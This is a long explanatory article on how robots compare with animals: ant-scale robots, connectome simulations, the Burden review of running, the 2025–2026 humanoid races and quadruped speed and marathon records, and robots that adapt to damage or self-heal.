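Robot groups have beaten ants at feats of strength, under conditions that suit the robots. In 2016 six microTug robots from Stanford, weighing about 100 grams in total, pulled an 1,800-kilogram car across polished concrete. Their adhesive, modelled on geckos' feet, works only on smooth surfaces. The largest well-known swarm consisted of 1,024 battery-powered Kilobots, each about 3 centimetres wide. On a flat table in 2014, they took about 12 hours to arrange themselves into shapes such as a star, with each robot communicating only with its neighbours. Ants,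 by contrast, build bridges over real gaps and take them apart when traffic falls.

### The wasp with 400 neurons

Robots may be limited by their bodies rather than by computing power. Burden bases this argument on a parasitic wasp that breaks down most of its roughly 7,400 neurons while it is a pupa. The adult has fewer than 400 left, but it can still fly and find the insects in which it lays its eggs. Burden, who specialises in control, thinks he would struggle to balance a pendulum upright with 400 neurons. He concludes that robots could be much more agile and robust with much less computing, if engineers had the right bodies and knew how to use them.

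The wasp may use far more than 400 neurons. Alexey Polilov, who described its nervous system in 2012, reached that figure by counting the neurons that still had a nucleus. Most of the others lose their nucleus and much of the cell around it, but their fibres remain and may go on carrying signals for the few days that the adult lives. Even 7,400 is a tiny number for an animal that flies, and Burden's conclusion doesn't depend on the figure of 400.

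Some robots already rely on their bodies for part of their control. According to ZME Science's *The world's smallest flying robot*, the 21-milligram magnetic flyer recovers from gentle collisions without sensors or an onboard controller. The 984-milligram flapping robot steadies itself mechanically. But these bodies only keep the robots upright. Finding a host requires senses that can pick out the right smell or shape, and a way to connect them to steering.

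### Copying the nervous system instead

Engineers who don't know what program to give a robot ant might copy one from an animal. The obvious place to start is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, but forty years later nobody has built a complete working simulation. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, or in many cases whether one neuron excites or inhibits the next. Neurons also affect others they aren't directly connected to, through chemicals that spread between cells.

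In December 2024 researchers in Beijing published BAAIWorm, one of the most complete attempts to simulate a worm. It has 136 detailed neurons and a simulated body that zigzags towards food. The researchers adjusted the connection strengths until the neurons' activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the model is partly copied and partly trained.

In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 50 megabytes, which any phone could hold. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. The model correctly predicted neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar, which suggests that the wiring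 alone determines a good deal of the fly's behavior.

The brain map didn't include the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings, though other teams released maps of the brain and cord together in 2025. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. But the brain model only selected and steered these actions through a few output neurons, while separate controllers produced the movements. This is still a long way from a copied brain that could run a robot. The obstacle is measuring what the neurons do and connecting them to a body, not computer speed.

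### Verdict by ability

| Ability | Closest robot | Mass and power | How close to an ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking on rough ground | ANYmal; HAMR-Jr at insect size | 50 kg, battery; 0.3 g, wire | Good when large, poor when small |
| Carrying loads | RoBeetle | 88 mg, methanol | Several times weaker |
| Finding the way home | Drone of van Dijk and colleagues | 56 g, battery | Close over short distances |
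| Endurance | RoBeetle | 88 mg, methanol | Hours rather than days, and very slow |
| Surviving falls | DASH | 16 g, battery | About equal |
| Group work | Kilobots | A few centimetres wide, battery | Simple tasks on a flat table |
| Living off found food, healing, reproducing | None | | Missing |

Robots have come closest to ants in surviving falls, which depends mostly on being small, and in navigation, where biologists had worked out much of the method and engineers could measure the error in centimetres. Copying evolution's solution to navigation worked well and took decades at most. Robots do worst when one tiny body has to do several things at once. A robot that carries its own battery can carry little weight in sensors, while an ant avoids this problem because it stores energy as fat and moves with muscle.

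Nobody has built a robot that lives off food it finds. In 2004, researchers in Bristol ran a robot called EcoBot II for days on dead flies, which microbes digested to produce electricity, but people had to supply the flies. *Tiny robot harvests battery power via skin on its feet* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes a newer approach, a crawling microrobot with a thin gel membrane on its foot that generates electricity from the metal and silicon surfaces it crawls on. It could be useful inside machinery, but it wouldn't work in a forest, which lacks those surfaces.

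An adult ant can't regrow a leg, but it can seal a wound. Florida carpenter ants also bite off a nestmate's injured leg, which makes the injured ant more likely to survive. Small robots in ordinary use have no comparable way to deal with damage.

The gap is largest in reproduction. According to Gardels, a leafcutter queen can produce as many as 200 million offspring, and her colony feeds them fungus that it grows from leaves. The robots in the table all need people to make their chips, actuators and batteries.

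## Why animals outran robots, and the running records of 2026

Robots came closest to matching ants when a machine had to do only one thing. Burden and colleagues found something similar for larger animals in their 2024 review of why animals can outrun robots. They began with the obvious explanation, that animals have better parts.

They defined running as any movement in which legs repeatedly touch and leave the ground, including walking and jumping. They took their figures from published studies and ignored any technology that no self-contained runner used. This excluded spider silk, which is very strong but forms no animal's skeleton, and nuclear reactors, which power submarines but not running robots. They found no principled way to average across such different bodies, so they picked representative examples and judged informally whether animals or robots were ahead.

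### Range, agility and robustness

The review first compares whole runners on three measures. *Range* is how far a runner can go without help. It depends on how much energy the runner carries and on its cost of transport, which is the energy $E$ it uses to move its weight $mg$ over a distance $d$:

$$\text{cost of transport} = \frac{E}{mgd}$$

In 2011 Ranger, a robot from Cornell University, walked 65 kilometres on one battery charge, using half as much energy per kilogram per kilometre as a walking person. But it took 31 hours on a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it. Exceptional human athletes, who can eat on the way, run hundreds of kilometres over several days on rough ground.

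*Agility* covers speed, jumping and turning. By 2024 some robots approached the speed of similar-sized animals on even ground, but animals were still faster at every size, and their lead grew on loose or uneven ground.

*Robustness* here means keeping range and agility despite growth, heavy loads or injury. A horse can run as a foal and still run when it weighs 20 times as much. A rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its weight without tiring, and some animals cross ground with bumps taller than they are. Robots of the time performed much worse with a heavy load or a damaged leg.

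### Comparing the parts

Burden and colleagues then divided each runner into five subsystems:

| Subsystem | Where animals were ahead | Where robots were ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Fat stores about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram, and fuel tanks refill at least ten times faster than animals digest food |
| Frame | Bone is very good at stopping cracks from spreading | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff as bone for its weight, and about 10 times as strong |
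| Actuation | Muscle produces 2 to 5 times the torque per kilogram of a motor without gears | Motors produce at least 10 times the power per kilogram |
| Sensing | A person has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors | Strain gauges detect much smaller deformations |
| Control | Brains have far more neurons and connections than comparable artificial networks | Signals take at least 1,000 times as long in nerves as in network cable |

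Fat provides so much usable energy because it is almost 90% fuel and because cells convert about 70% of its energy into a form that muscles can use, while petrol engines convert about 25%. The factor of 50 is approximate, since the separate figures of 6.7 and about 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram give a ratio closer to 30. Muscle's advantage in torque disappears in robots the size of a dog or a person if engineers add suitable gears and a spring. Motors also convert more than 90% of their energy into movement, compared with about 30% for muscle.

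Larger runners have longer to react before they hit the ground, so Burden and colleagues compared the delays in nerves and cable relative to the natural period of a leg's swing. Animals can't close a gap this large, and must partly make up for slow nerves by predicting what their bodies will do next.

Animals' parts outperformed robots' parts at insect size, which fits how motors and batteries perform worse as they shrink. At the size of a dog or a person, robots' parts matched or beat animals' parts in most respects, but the robots still ran worse than the animals.

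### A cyborg built from the best of both

To test whether parts could explain why animals outrun robots, Burden and colleagues imagined a runner that combined the best of biology and engineering. It would burn fat, move carbon-fibre limbs with muscle, and have sensors all over its body that send signals through fast cables to an enormous artificial brain. They suspect that roboticists still couldn't make it run as well as an animal, even in a simulation where frames never break, motors are ideal and the controller knows the exact state of the body.

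They conclude by elimination that animals' advantage lies mostly in integration, or how well the parts work together. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because nobody has built the cyborg and elimination works only if the list of parts is complete. For example, the review treats cooling as a limit on motors and muscles rather than as a separate subsystem, but heat mattered a lot in the records of 2026.

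The review lists four obstacles to integration. The first is the lack of good measurements of agility and robustness. Even a robot's range is undefined until someone specifies the terrain and the task.

Trade-offs are another obstacle. A bigger battery stores more energy but makes the robot heavier, so the motors work harder and produce more heat. Parts can also behave differently together than they do alone. This is called emergence, and it can help. For example, a spring between a motor and a joint lets the joint produce a lot of torque but still give way when the foot hits something, which makes the whole leg easier to control. Engineers often can't discover a trade-off or a helpful interaction until they put the parts together.

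The remaining obstacle is the number of possible combinations of design choices. A robot with 20 design choices and 10 options for each could be built in $10^{20}$ ways. A computer that tested a million designs every second would need about three million years to try them all. Burden and colleagues therefore recommend designing small groups of parts, such as the motor with its spring, and then combining the groups.

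If they are right, robots could improve a lot without new materials or artificial muscles. That would be good news for directed design, because engineers could make progress by searching for better combinations of parts they can already buy.

### Two half-marathons in Beijing

In April 2025 Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots. Twenty-one robots took part and only six finished, according to Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Humanoid robots just raced alongside human runners*, robots regularly fell over or lost their heads, and at least one spun out of control and knocked its operator down.

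Under generous rules, teams could control their robots remotely, change batteries, and even replace the whole robot during the race, with a ten-minute penalty for each replacement (Beijing Municipal Government, *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town*, 2025).

A year later more than 100 teams entered, and a robot called Lightning, from the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Lightning averaged 7.0 metres per second, compared with 2.2 for the previous year's winner.

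The organisers had changed the rules to favour robots that found their own way, multiplying the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that a remotely controlled Lightning finished in 48:19, faster than the winner. The multiplier raised its time to about 57:59. The draft rules, which Sun (2025) describes in *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*, also required operators to stay in their vehicles unless they had a good reason to get out.

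Autonomous robots still had human help. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that the rules let people intervene in four kinds of situation, and that staff followed in vehicles in case batteries ran low or overheated. Teams could change a battery in under ten seconds without restarting the robot, and one team needed only one change. A judge in a golf cart accompanied each robot and recorded battery changes and rule violations, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026).

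Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1990 that moving around was the hard part of intelligence, objected that the robot couldn't interact with the world "because it's all pre-mapped", according to SlashGear's *A Humanoid Robot Raced In The Beijing Half Marathon*. He also asked how many people and vehicles had supported the robots. The course was harder than a running track, with slopes of up to 8%, narrow sections and turns of nearly 90 degrees. But Scientific American reports that a Lightning robot crashed into a barricade, fell, and waited for its handlers to stand it up, whereas a human runner would normally get up alone.

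Better parts seem to have contributed to the faster times. Some teams used liquid cooling, which lowered the temperature of the main joints from 70–80°C to around 60°C. Honor adapted its cooling system from its phones. China Today also credits stronger motors, more flexible joints and higher peak torque. This is some evidence that integration doesn't explain the whole gap, though a team still has to fit a cooling system into a leg without making the leg too heavy or stiff.

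### The sprint records and the barrier

Humanoid robots beat human sprint records in August 2026, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. On the opening day Tiangong Ultra, which had won the slow half-marathon of 2025, ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Three days later another run took 8.86 seconds. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives the winning time in the final, on 26 August, as 8.64 seconds. Tiangong Ultra also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, nearly five seconds faster than the human record, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026).

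Several finalists, including the winner, then ran into a padded barrier behind the finish line. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes staff spraying fallen robots with fire extinguishers as sparks flew from some of them. People carried almost all the runners away on stretchers.

The clock stops at the finish line, so a team that wants to win has little reason to make its robot good at stopping. A runner with speed $v$ that slows down at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. A robot that crosses the line at 12 metres per second and slows by 3 metres per second every second needs another 24 metres. It also has to stay balanced while it shortens its stride, which is a different problem from running at a steady speed.

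Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the 8.86-second run a significant milestone in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). He pointed out that balance, impacts and mechanical robustness get harder to manage as speed increases. But he thought the fall raised more important questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and carry on after a mistake. The sprint seems to be a real advance in control, though still far from what a person can do on a crowded pavement.

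### A quadruped with useful leg weight

*Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how designers made a robot faster. It describes BP2, a 36-kilogram four-legged robot that reached 10.74 metres per second on concrete. WildCat, a robot more than four times as heavy, had held the previous quadruped record of 8.8 metres per second for years.

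Engineers had usually made robot legs as light as possible, because a light leg takes less torque to swing and is easier to simulate. But cheetahs and greyhounds have heavy legs. Tao and colleagues wondered whether a heavy leg could help. They took the idea from Christiaan Huygens's 1665 observation that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam gradually fell into step. Each clock moved the beam slightly, which moved the other clock.

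Their simplest model has two pendulums, each of mass $m$, under a beam of mass $M$ that can slide sideways. With $R = M/m$ and suitable units, the torque a motor needs to drive pendulum $i$ through a given swing is

$$u_i = \tilde{u}_i + \frac{\cos\theta_i}{R+2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\left(\sin\theta_j\,\theta_j'^2 - \cos\theta_j\,\theta_j''\right)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the angle of pendulum $j$, $\theta_j'$ is how fast the angle changes, and $\theta_j''$ is its acceleration. The first term, $\tilde{u}_i$, is the torque the motor would need if the beam couldn't move. The rest comes from inertial coupling, in which moving masses push on each other through the body that connects them.

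When both pendulums make small swings in step, the formula simplifies, and the torque needed to accelerate each one falls to $R/(R+2)$ of its value with a fixed beam. If the beam weighs as much as one pendulum, that's a third. The torque falls because the beam slides the opposite way, so the weights travel less far through space for the same change in angle. A very heavy beam hardly moves, so it reduces the torque very little. If the pendulums swing in opposite directions, their pushes on the beam cancel and the torque isn't reduced at all.

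The robot's trunk acts as the beam. At 10 metres per second, each thigh has to switch very quickly from swinging back to swinging forward. Tao and colleagues calculate that this takes about 250 newton-metres of torque, two and a half times the motor's peak. In the gait they found, the motion of the trunk and the rest of the legs supplies the remaining torque at the right moment.

### Searching for a body and a gait together

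To find that gait, Tao and colleagues divided one stride into a series of moments and had a computer calculate the joint angles, speeds, torques and ground forces at each one, along with the lengths of the stride's four phases. Every solution had to obey the laws of motion, stay within the motors' limits, reach the target speed and return the robot to its starting posture by the end of the stride. Among solutions that met these constraints, the computer searched for one with low mechanical power, low loads on the motors and feet, and smooth changes in force. The researchers set up the problem so that the computer could use gradients to guide the search.

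They then let the computer choose the robot's gear ratio, leg length and spring stiffness as well as its gait. These choices interact with the gait. A higher gear ratio, for example, gives a joint more torque but lowers its top speed, so the best ratio and the best gait depend on each other. The search produced a gear ratio of 8.5, legs 35 centimetres long and a spring stiffness of 6,000 newtons per metre.

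This addresses several of the obstacles to integration. Speed is easy to measure, the model represents the trade-offs, and the gradient makes it unnecessary to try every combination. The optimization produced gaits that used inertial coupling because those gaits put less load on the motors, even though coupling was not part of the objective.

People still made many of the decisions. They fixed the order in which the feet touch the ground, copied the feet from cheetah paws and sprinting shoes, and chose only three properties of the body for the computer to adjust. They trained the robot's actual controller separately, by reinforcement learning in simulation. It runs on an Intel Atom, a modest tablet chip, which is further evidence that fast running doesn't take much computing power.

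BP2's hind-leg motors peaked at about 1,600 to 1,800 watts. HOUND, the previous record holder among electric quadrupeds, has motors with similar peak power but reached only 6.5 metres per second. This suggests that much of BP2's extra speed came from better use of its motors, although the comparison isn't a controlled test of inertial coupling because the two robots differ in other ways.

BP2 ran 100 metres in 12.2 seconds, a second slower than a professional sprinter in the same tests. It lost nearly all of that second in the first five metres, where the sprinter accelerated twice as fast. On a treadmill it reached 13.2 metres per second, and it stayed above 10 metres per second for 86 seconds before heat stopped it. Its most heavily loaded hip motor heated up by about 1.8 degrees per second, or roughly 155 degrees in total. The model covers only straight running, and the researchers used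 lasers to check that the ground was flat.

Animals of BP2's size are still faster. Tao and colleagues cite a formula for the top speed of a typical mammal with a mass of $m$ kilograms, in kilometres per hour:

$$v = 25.5\,m^{0.26}\left(1 - e^{-22m^{-0.6}}\right)$$

The formula gives about 60 kilometres per hour, or 17 metres per second, for 36 kilograms, and BP2 reached about 65% of that outdoors. It gives about 17.5 metres per second for a 70-kilogram mammal, while Bolt's fastest stretch was a little over 12. People are slow for their size, so even the fastest person is one of the easier animals for a robot to outrun.

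### A marathon on one charge

The humanoid races allowed battery changes, so their results are weak evidence of range. RAIBO2, a quadruped from the Korean university KAIST, provided better evidence by running a full marathon on one charge in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds. The study appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, but KAIST dates the run to November 2024, only seven months after Burden and colleagues published their review.

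Zhao (2026) reports in *四足机器人跑完马拉松* that RAIBO2 had a cost of transport of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for a human runner. The robot used 1,280 of its battery's 2,016 watt-hours and could probably have gone another 25 kilometres. Its projected total of 67 kilometres is about as far as Ranger walked, but RAIBO2 moved more than four times as fast, on a road course with 286 metres of elevation change.

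As Krywko explains in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*, the KAIST team first worked out where walking robots waste energy. About two thirds of the waste is heat from the motors and their electronics, and the rest is lost to friction in the gears, slipping feet and the jolt of each step. The researchers made the legs lighter and used the weight they saved for a bigger battery. They also redesigned the motor electronics and trained the robot in simulation to put its feet down softly. *RAIBO2*, an earlier version of the paper, explains that trade-offs between these losses meant the team had to optimise the hardware and software together, and here too the improvement came largely from integration.

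Fat is still a much lighter way to store energy than a battery, though. A battery that holds about 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram would have to weigh more than 6 kilograms to store the energy RAIBO2 used. A 70-kilogram runner with a cost of transport of 0.37 uses more energy over a marathon, about 3 kilowatt-hours, but less than half a kilogram of body fat can supply it.

The robot carried a camera but had no software to interpret the road, so people steered it remotely in 10-kilometre shifts. Katie Byl, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Krywko that it was "basically running blind". Adding such software will use more power, so the KAIST team is working on smaller onboard networks and sensors.

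### What the races left out

Robots improved very quickly on the measures that people chose to pursue. In April 2025 the best humanoid took almost three times as long as the fastest people to run a half-marathon, and a year later a humanoid beat the human record. This supports the view that engineers can search much faster than evolution once they have a clear goal. It also fits Burden and colleagues' view that missing measurements hold robotics back. But roads and tracks are easier to simulate than mud or rubble, and Chinese companies worked hard on humanoids over the same period, so good measurement may not be the only reason for the progress.

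None of the records measured robustness. The organisers in Beijing left rubble out of the half-marathon and put it in a separate emergency-response contest, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Marathon Ahead* (2026). A race could test robustness if organisers put stones on part of the course without telling the teams where, strapped a 10-kilogram pack to each runner halfway round, and banned handlers from touching a robot that falls. Most fit human runners would still finish, though more slowly, but we can't reliably predict from the 2026 results how many robots would.

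## Recovering from damage: repair and adaptation in animals and robots

An injured animal changes how it moves, often within a few steps, while its body repairs the damage over weeks or months. Robots have become good at adjusting their movements after damage, but they can barely repair themselves.

### What animals do after an injury

Most insects support themselves on three legs at a time, the front and hind legs on one side and the middle leg on the other, while the other three swing forward. An insect that loses both middle legs starts moving diagonally opposite legs together, as a trotting horse does. If it kept its old rhythm, it would have to stand on two legs on the same side and would tip over. It changes gait almost immediately, so it probably doesn't have to learn the new one by trial and error.

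Harvestmen, long-legged relatives of spiders, shed legs to escape predators and can't regrow them. In 2020 the biologist Ignacio Escalante and colleagues found that harvestmen were much slower just after losing three legs, or two on the same side. They regained their original speed within two days, partly by changing their posture and stride.

Repair takes longer. When a person breaks a bone, blood clots around the break within hours, and cartilage bridges the gap over the next two or three weeks. Bone then gradually replaces the cartilage. A broken wrist usually takes six to eight weeks to heal and a broken shin about four months. Cells keep reshaping the bone long after that.

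The body also replaces parts that haven't been injured. An adult makes roughly 330 billion new cells a day, most of them blood cells. The cells lining the gut last only a few days, and bone cells rebuild about a tenth of the skeleton every year, which removes small cracks before they can grow. But people can't regrow a leg or much of the cartilage in a worn joint, and scar tissue mostly replaces damaged heart muscle.

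An injured animal can limp without growing new tissue, but limping doesn't repair the leg. A dog that has learned to walk on three legs would be in serious trouble if it lost another. Similarly, a robot that can adapt to damage but not repair it may survive an accident, but it won't last for decades if its parts keep wearing out.

### A robot that modelled its own body

Engineers used to prepare robots for damage by listing the likely faults, adding sensors to detect them and programming a response to each. That fails as soon as something breaks that isn't on the list. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson tried another approach, with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints and no description of how its body fitted together. It worked as follows:

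1. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted.
2. An evolutionary algorithm looked for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way, and kept several that fitted the data.
3. The program chose the movement on which these models disagreed most, because its result would rule out the most models. The robot made that movement and went back to step 2.
4. After 16 movements, the program used the best model to search for a gait in simulation, and the robot walked with it.

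When the researchers shortened one leg, the sensor readings no longer matched the model. The program corrected the model and found a gait that suited the shorter leg.

The quality of the gait was limited by the accuracy of the model, and a damaged body is hard to model accurately. In 2013 Koos, Cully and Mouret avoided this problem with their T-Resilience algorithm, which kept the model of the undamaged robot and learned which gaits the model predicted wrongly. A six-legged robot needed about 25 tests and 20 minutes to recover.

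### A map of gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, cut this to about a minute by doing most of the search before the robot was damaged. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors, and describing a gait took 36 numbers, far too many to search by experiment on a broken robot. They therefore sorted gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, from never to always in steps of a quarter. With five options for each of six legs, this gave $5^6 = 15{,}625$ categories.

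A computer simulated millions of gaits on an undamaged robot and kept the fastest one it found in each category. The resulting map held about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds. Many were slower than the best gait for a healthy robot, but their variety made them useful after damage. If the middle left leg breaks, for example, the map already contains fairly fast gaits that hardly use it.

After damage, the robot tries a gait that the map rates highly and measures its actual speed with a depth camera. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits too. If it has tested gait $x_1$ and measured a speed of $y$, the new prediction for any other gait $x$ is

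$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = p(x) + k(x, x_1)\,\big[\,y - p(x_1)\,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the speed predicted by the map, and $k$ measures how similar the two gaits are, from 1 for identical gaits down to almost 0 for very different ones. (This is the rule for a single test with no measurement error. The full version, called a Gaussian process, combines all the tests so far and also tracks how uncertain each prediction is.)

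Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, but the damaged robot walks at only 0.05, which is 0.25 too slow. Gait B is very similar to A, with $k = 0.8$, so its prediction drops from 0.28 to 0.08. Gait C is much less similar, with $k = 0.1$, so its prediction drops only from 0.26 to 0.235. One failed test therefore lowers the predictions for all the gaits similar to A, and the robot tries something like C next. It also gives some preference to gaits whose predictions are uncertain.

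The robot stops testing gaits when one reaches at least 90% of the highest speed the map still predicts for any gait. For example, if C runs at 0.22 and no remaining prediction is above 0.24, the robot uses C.

Cully and colleagues tested the robot with a shortened leg, an unpowered leg, a missing leg and two missing legs. It typically recovered in 66 seconds, after eight tests. With one leg missing it reached 0.21 metres per second, about two thirds of its speed when undamaged, and with two missing it reached 0.17. With a standard hand-designed gait, the damaged robot reached only 0.03 to 0.05. The method also worked on a robot arm with 14 different combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, usually in less than 30 seconds.

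The map was essential, because the same kind of search found no working gait when the researchers applied it directly to the 36 numbers. Like the raven's five trials with a stone, the robot's eight tests relied on a great deal of earlier preparation. The robot's goal was also easy to measure, and with six legs it could try a bad gait without much risk of a fall, whereas a humanoid might fall and damage itself further during the tests.

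### Controllers trained on broken robots

Newer controllers mostly skip the tests. Researchers train a neural network on thousands of simulated robots whose motors fail at random moments, so the network learns to control a damaged robot before it runs a real one. It detects faults from recent sensor readings. If it sends a command to bend a knee and the knee doesn't move as it should, something is probably wrong with the knee.

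Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, found that a controller learned much better when it received its sensor readings from a fiftieth of a second earlier as well as the current ones. Longer histories added little, so the controller needed very little memory. Their robot weighs 68 kilograms, and a robot that heavy can't keep its balance by taking many quick steps, as a small one can. They therefore let the network adjust the rhythm of the steps as well as the angles of the joints. In simulation, the robot usually switched to three legs when a knee failed, but when a hip motor failed it could still put some weight on the damaged leg. The real robot kept walking after a rear knee lost power, though only on flat ground, and the paper doesn't report a success rate.

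In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) mounted an arm on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, which had to pick up an object from the floor and put it on a table with one leg joint impaired. To reach low or high, the robot has to tilt its whole body, and it may fall if it leans over the bad leg. One part of the controller identifies the faulty joint, which took about a twentieth of a second in a simulated test, and another limits how far the body leans towards that joint.

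| Fault in one leg joint | Successes out of 20, 50 cm table | 75 cm table | 90 cm table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakened motor | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| No power | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| Locked joint | 16 | 14 | 9 |

The robot finished the task in 139 of the 180 trials and stayed on its feet in 164. The locked-joint results are the most informative, because the controller had trained only on weak and dead motors. At the highest table, the controller was often too conservative and did not lean the robot back far enough to reach it.

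In simulation, the robot survived 80.8% of trials with a dead motor, averaged over six joints, compared with 29.4% for an earlier controller. The comparison is slightly unfair because the earlier controller had no way to handle faults. The new controller's survival rate was 70.3% without the part that limits leaning.

Both of these controllers deal with one faulty joint at a time. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) also covers the loss of both hind legs, after which a Go2 drags its body along with its front legs. Its controller has a separate set of network layers trained for each pattern of failure, and switches to the right set once another network has identified the fault. This controller did better than a single network of similar size, and its advantage grew with the severity of the failure. However, someone has to decide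 in advance which failures to train for.

Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, tried to avoid that. They trained one controller on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and gave it a memory of up to about 18 seconds that carries over from a fall to the next attempt. None of the generated robots had three legs. When the researchers locked a knee on a walking Go2, it tipped forwards at first, then shifted its weight back and was walking on the other three legs within two or three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before it began to move forwards with large swings of its thighs. A two-legged version without ankle motors fell on its first two attempts and walked on the third.

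These are the most animal-like recoveries so far, but Liu and colleagues report them as demonstrations, without saying how often recovery failed. Training the controller also took about 500 times as much computing as training one for a single robot.

Recovery times have fallen from 20 minutes in 2013 to a few seconds in 2025. The robots and injuries differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but engineers have clearly made fast progress. The tests are still simpler than real accidents. Researchers often create a fault by changing the commands to a motor in software, which leaves the rest of the robot undamaged. A robot that falls down a slope may bend its frame, damage a sensor and loosen a cable at once.

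### The modular robot of March 2026

A robot can also survive damage because of how its body is built. Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (March 2026) announced robots that had evolved in a computer and could keep moving after losing limbs. It described an algorithm that bred and mutated designs, and legs that could break off, roll back and rejoin the robot. The scientific paper describes something different, so the robots are not as good an example of evolution producing resilience as the announcement suggests.

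*Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes robots built from identical modules. Each module consists of two 24-centimetre rods joined by a ball, which contains a motor, a battery, sensors and a small computer. A single module can roll at 0.46 metres per second and jump 37 centimetres. It has 18 places where another module can attach, so two modules can fit together in 435 ways and five in roughly 100 billion.

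To search these designs, the researchers trained a network to compress each one into eight numbers. They then used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how good untested designs are likely to be and uses it to choose what to test next. For each chosen design, the computer trained a controller from scratch and scored how well the robot moved. Yu and colleagues use evolutionary words such as "genotype" and "fitness landscape", but this was directed design, because a model guided the search and the program didn't breed from the best designs.

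The researchers built three designs from the search, with three, four and five modules, and a four-legged robot of their own design with a flexible spine. The controllers had been trained only on flat ground, but all four robots walked outdoors over grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots. They could also get up after being flipped over.

The damage tests used the human-designed robot. Yu and colleagues first trained separate controllers for the intact robot and for versions that had lost one leg, both hind legs, or all but one module. They then trained a single network to imitate all of these controllers. This network receives no information about which parts are missing. It keeps sending commands to detached modules and has to detect the change from the resulting movement.

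The researchers then cut the physical robot in three ways that the network hadn't trained on, the last of which left only one module. The new controller moved the robot further than the original one each time, and it was no slower when the robot was intact. In simulation it also worked reasonably well when dead modules were still attached, which it hadn't trained on either.

A detached leg can roll away by itself, and did so on concrete and uneven bricks but not on grass. It can't rejoin the robot. People fasten the modules together with nuts and bolts, and Yu and colleagues state that the robots can't yet attach modules or repair themselves. During the experiments, a separate computer ran the controllers over Wi-Fi for convenience, although the researchers think the basic controllers could fit on a module.

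The resilience therefore came from people's decision, before the search began, to give every module its own motor, battery and computer. This makes the robot heavier, because the ball accounts for more than 70% of a module's weight and a robot with five modules has to carry five of them. Animals' organs are less spread out. A cockroach can survive losing a leg because the leg contains nothing the rest of the body needs, but a dog can't survive being cut in half because neither half has all the organs it needs.

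### Repairing the body

Self-healing materials come closest to the way skin closes a cut. In 2001 engineers at the University of Illinois mixed tiny capsules of liquid into a plastic. A crack breaks the capsules open, and the liquid flows into the crack and hardens. The plastic regained up to 75% of its toughness, but each capsule works only once.

Other materials have chemical bonds that can break and form again, so they can heal repeatedly in the same place. In 2017 researchers in Brussels made soft grippers and artificial muscles from such a rubber. After a cut, gentle heating restored nearly all of their performance. In 2022 a group at Cornell University built a soft four-legged robot with light-carrying fibres that both sensed damage and healed at room temperature. It recovered from six cuts to one leg, each within a minute, and, like an injured animal, adjusted its gait to suit the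 damage.

These materials can close a cut, but they can't replace a missing piece. The cut surfaces have to touch, and the molecules need some freedom to move before they can rejoin, which is why many of the materials are soft. Most of what wears out in a walking robot is hard or electrical, such as gears, bearings, cables and batteries. Bone can be stiff and still heal because it has living cells and a blood supply that brings them material.

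A robot that can't heal a part might still be able to replace it. In 2007 a group at the University of Pennsylvania showed a modular robot that could reassemble itself after a kick broke it into three pieces. The pieces found each other with cameras and joined with magnets. All the parts still worked, however, so the robot didn't have to replace any of them.

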